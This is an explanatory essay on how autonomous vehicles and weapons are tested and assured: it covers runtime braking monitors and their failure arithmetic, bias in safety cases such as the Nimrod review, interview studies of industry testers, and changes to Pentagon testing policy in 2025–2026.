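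At 15 mph, the delivery vehicle covers 6.7 metres a second. If its brakes take half a second to respond and then slow it by 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 9 metres to stop. A monitor could apply the brakes whenever anything solid is within 11 metres on the path ahead. Engineers would have to verify the distance calculation, the monitor's code, its sensors and the brakes, but they would not have to explain why the neural network that plans the route had not planned a stop.

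If the planner makes a dangerous choice once in 10,000 miles and the monitor stops 99% of these choices, the vehicle will have a dangerous failure about once in a million miles. The 99% figure would be supported if the monitor stopped 300 independent dangerous choices without a miss. Testers can stage these choices on a track instead of driving three million miles to encounter them, but the staged choices have to resemble the ones the planner actually makes.

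The calculation also assumes that the monitor can detect what the planner missed. If both use the same lidar, and 5% of dangerous choices occur because the lidar returned no echo, the monitor will miss all of these. The vehicle will then have a dangerous failure about once in 168,000 miles, or six times as often as calculated. A separate sensor would help, as long as it doesn't miss the same objects.

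Monitors work best when one simple action is nearly always safe. A slow vehicle in a business park, for example, can usually just stop. But stopping would be a poor choice on a railway crossing, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight. After the Cruise taxi hit the pedestrian, staying still was safer than pulling over, but a monitor that checked only for obstacles ahead might have allowed it to move.

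A monitor also does not assess the quality of the system's other decisions. A vehicle that brakes for every leaf will rarely injure anyone but will deliver few parcels, so it fails Tate's condition that the system do its job well. Engineers who raise the monitor's threshold to avoid needless stops face the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as the designers of the Doppler radar.

Autonomous weapons are even harder to monitor. A monitor can keep an armed drone inside a boundary, or stop it firing after a deadline or near a hospital marked on its map, but it cannot use a simple rule to check whether the vehicle the drone is targeting belongs to the enemy. That judgement requires the same perception and reasoning that made the drone hard to assess.

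### When the conclusion comes first

The engineers who write an assurance case usually want the system approved. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that this invites confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and to interpret ambiguous evidence as support. She argued that engineers should instead look for ways the system could be unsafe.

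In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case, which should have identified the danger, was full of errors. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people compiling the safety case treated it as paperwork to confirm that assumption.

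That assumption also shows the risk of relying on results alone. Because of a long service record, people had stopped looking for a fault that was in the design.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and clearer. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would think about danger instead of trying to prove safety. Defenders can add that a written argument at least gives critics something to examine. If BAE Systems had only needed to fill in a certificate, investigators would have found it harder to show where the reasoning failed.

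John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute proposed a more thorough remedy, which they call eliminative argumentation. Engineers list reasons to doubt each part of the case, then try to eliminate them. For the claim that the delivery vehicle detects pedestrians in time, they would ask:

- Is there a direct counterexample, such as a pedestrian it detected too late?
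- Could the evidence be wrong, for instance because the track's timing equipment was inaccurate?
- Could the evidence be right and the claim still false, because every pedestrian in the tests was standing upright?

The engineers become more confident as they resolve these doubts, and they use the remaining ones to decide what to test next. But the proportion resolved is not a probability, so resolving 19 of 20 doubts does not justify 95% confidence. The last doubt may be the most serious, and the list includes only those the team thought of. People who overlooked a hazard when writing the argument may overlook it again when listing doubts.

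Independent reviewers might think of different doubts. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had approved BAE Systems' work without properly checking it. Reviewers need enough time, skill and access to find faults, and the authority to delay approval when they do. A regulator could test them by planting known flaws in a safety case and counting how many they find. Such a test would also help show whether listing doubts reduces bias in practice, which is plausible but hard to measure.

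### What practitioners report

In *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems*, Song, Engström and Runeson (2021) reviewed 45 papers, held a focus group of eight people and interviewed five others from industry. They found that testers faced unpredictable surroundings, complex systems and a shortage of accessible data, with no settled standards or guidelines. They also describe the difficulty of working out which part of a scenario led to a failure. The focus group met in April 2020 and came from a network of testers in southern Sweden. Half of its members were academics or doctoral students, so the study is better evidence of the problems specialists recognised at the time than of how companies generally worked.

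A later study suggests that standards have not removed the difficulty. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving, each at a different company, in six countries. They described several ways of deciding when to stop testing:

- Some compared results with requirements they had set before the tests.
- Some used measures of performance or of how many scenarios they had covered.
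- Two looked for saturation, the point at which more driving no longer produced surprises. At one of their companies, each stage of release had its own mileage target.
- Two said they relied partly on experience when the boundary was unclear.
- Two said that time and resources also limited how much they tested.

Saturation, the point at which further testing stops revealing new faults, can be misleading. If a fault appears once in a million miles, a team that drives 100,000 miles has about a 90% chance of not seeing it. The team may conclude that the system is mature when it has found only the common faults.

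One interviewee used a formal assurance case but still found it difficult to define "safe enough", and said that doing so may involve ethical, legal and organisational judgement. Others said that established safety arguments do not transfer easily to systems that learn. The interviewees described practical ways to collect more scenarios, make simulations more realistic and retrieve data, but none reported a generally effective way to set acceptance criteria, justify the safety of a learned component or reproduce an intermittent failure.

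Testers can't diagnose a decision by replaying it unless the failure recurs. A tester at a large Chinese car maker described critical failures that appeared only occasionally and could not be repeated under the same conditions. Another interviewee had trouble getting complete logs from vehicles abroad, partly because of restrictions on moving data across borders. A third reported that a model can behave differently after engineers convert and compress it to run on a vehicle's computer. Any of these problems could weaken an assurance case that had looked complete.

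The interviews show that competent companies still struggle to decide when the evidence is enough, but not how common the struggle is or whether a company elsewhere has resolved it. Song and colleagues already knew seven of the nine interviewees or had met them through earlier work with industry. None of the nine was based in the United States, where Waymo built its record. The researchers relied on what the interviewees told them and did not inspect any tests. Even if the nine companies had been chosen at random and 28% of all companies had a solution, there would be about a 5% chance (0.72⁹) that none of the nine had one.

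The researchers propose a six-stage process that begins with a safety claim and feeds experience from the road back into later tests. They have not tried it on an industrial project and do not claim that it makes vehicles safer.

### Testing capacity at the Pentagon

In March 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Safe and Effective*, a set of recommendations on how the Pentagon tests AI and autonomous systems. *Safe and Effective* proposes using a system's characteristics to decide whether it needs special attention, instead of relying on programmes or vendors to report it. That would address the problem the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had when it asked programmes to identify themselves and none replied.

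CNAS also wants contracts to require developers to share how they designed a system, so that testers are not surprised by "hidden AI". It recommends giving testers and contractors the same validated simulators, and involving operators early, when changes are cheap. Some of its proposals would speed up testing. For example, CNAS thinks safety rules for test ranges, which evolved around aircraft and vehicles with people aboard, should reflect the different risks of uncrewed machines.

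Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the Pentagon's first AI chief, warned at the study's launch that competition with China could lead officials to skimp on testing. He argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that troops would then discover on the battlefield, as the enemy tried to counter them, that their systems don't work as intended.

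Two months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to 46 people, about half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. His memorandum said that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that hindered the rapid deployment of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. The cut left fewer people outside the armed services to check whether operational tests are adequate and report the results to Congress. It did not directly reduce the number of tests, because the services run most of them themselves. Four months after the cut, the department published its guidebook on testing autonomous systems, which gave more ambitious advice on testing at a time when fewer people were available to review tests independently.

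Policy in 2026 has put more weight on speed. On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The stated aim, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, is to keep pace with AI's rapidly evolving capabilities. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quotes another aim from the memorandum, to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The deadline was 3 September, and a revision could change any requirement in the 2023 version.

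The harm caused by delay can justify some of this haste. A drone that could clear mines protects nobody until it is approved, and a review written for the technology of 2012 or 2023 may require evidence that no longer matters. Annual revision could also bring in better methods sooner. But the memorandum is aimed at "unnecessary" barriers, and officials can identify those only if they know what problems a test or review has been catching. The Pentagon has published little about that.

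Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks of any revision that compresses testing or reduces commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. Senators Coons and Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) to set legal requirements for how the department reviews and verifies autonomous weapons. A defense secretary can rewrite a directive without Congress, but would need Congress to change these requirements if the bill became law.
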